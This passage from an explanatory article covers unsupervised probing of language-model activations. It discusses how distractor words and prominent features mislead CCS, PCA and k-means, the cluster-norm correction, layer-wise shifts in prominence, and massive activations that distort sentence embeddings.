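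In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes might only detect whether the proposed answer matches the word in her statement, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents her beliefs.

The results were weaker when the prompt only implied Alice's view. She always gave wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct ones.

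### Normalising each cluster separately

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how "Banana" can affect the result even though it occurs in both texts of a pair and should cancel when the vectors are subtracted. A model may represent combinations of words as well as individual words. If "positive" followed by "Banana" has its own representation, the difference between the two texts depends on which word follows.

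In a simplified version, the difference for each pair is

D + b·δ + s·t

D is the average difference between the two answers. The number b is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and s is 1 or −1 depending on which answer is true. Subtracting the overall means removes D and leaves b·δ + s·t. If δ and t are at right angles and δ is longer, PC1 points along δ and k-means with two clusters separates "Banana" from "Shed", just as it separated articles from bills.

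The proposed correction averages the two vectors in each pair, clusters the averages with HDBSCAN, and then normalises the positive and negative texts separately within each cluster. If the clusters match the two words, this removes b·δ as well as D. The truth component points in opposite directions in the two texts of a pair, so it cancels in their average and shouldn't affect the clusters.

On Mistral-7B with random words added, the correction raised the PCA method's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.81 and CCS's from 0.53 to 0.77. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues point out that the correction can't distinguish what the model knows from what a character in the text believes. They also failed to reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion on three other models, where both the original and the corrected CCS did well.

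The correction may also fail because both texts in a pair contain the same film review, so averaging doesn't remove the review's sentiment. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, s would be the same for every pair in a cluster, and normalising would erase the truth component too. Erasing clusters that turn out to follow topic carries the same risk.

### When the wanted property is the most prominent

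*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) provides further evidence that prominence matters. It reports that most methods found the most prominent feature in a dataset, whatever question was in the prompt. They did well when the question was about political leaning or toxicity, the most prominent features, and poorly when it was about something else in the same texts.

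Prominence also changes between layers. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained probes on every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Unsupervised probes' performance jumped at a certain layer, which came earlier in the larger models of each family. This may be because the wanted property becomes the largest difference between the paired texts at that layer.

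In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) observed such a change in five models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they used k-means to group the last token's vectors into four clusters. Between two neighbouring layers in the middle or later part of each network, IsoScore fell sharply and the clusters began to match the correct answer letters. In one test, the adjusted Rand index rose from 0.16 to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.08 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B. When Coskun and colleagues intervened to keep the variance more evenly spread, the clusters weakened and the models' accuracy fell.

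Uneven variance can therefore be part of how a model reaches an answer. But these clusters correspond to the letter the model is about to produce, which is easier to detect than truth in general. K-means succeeded because the vectors differed mainly by answer, and an analyst without labels couldn't have known that in advance.

### Comparison with sentence embeddings

The outlying Quora sentences had extreme activations on many different neurons, so removing one direction wouldn't have kept them off the lists. Massive activations, by contrast, lie mostly along a single direction, and removing it is enough to restore recurrence. In Pythia-160M, removing the first principal component raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 4 to 86 per cent, and removing up to 49 more components added little or nothing.

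A few unusual tokens can themselves create the dominant direction. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. An analyst who only wants to study ordinary tokens can leave the unusual ones out, but an autoencoder that has to replace the model's activations still needs to handle them. When Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 activations without such tokens and then tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance.

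Massive activations can also distort sentence vectors made by averaging a language model's middle-layer activations. Suppose the first token has the value 1,500 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there. The average is then about 150 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 15 for one of 100, so k-means may simply group sentences by length. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this in models such as GPT-2. In models where later tokens also have massive activations, the analyst would need to find and exclude those tokens too, or remove the shared direction before averaging.
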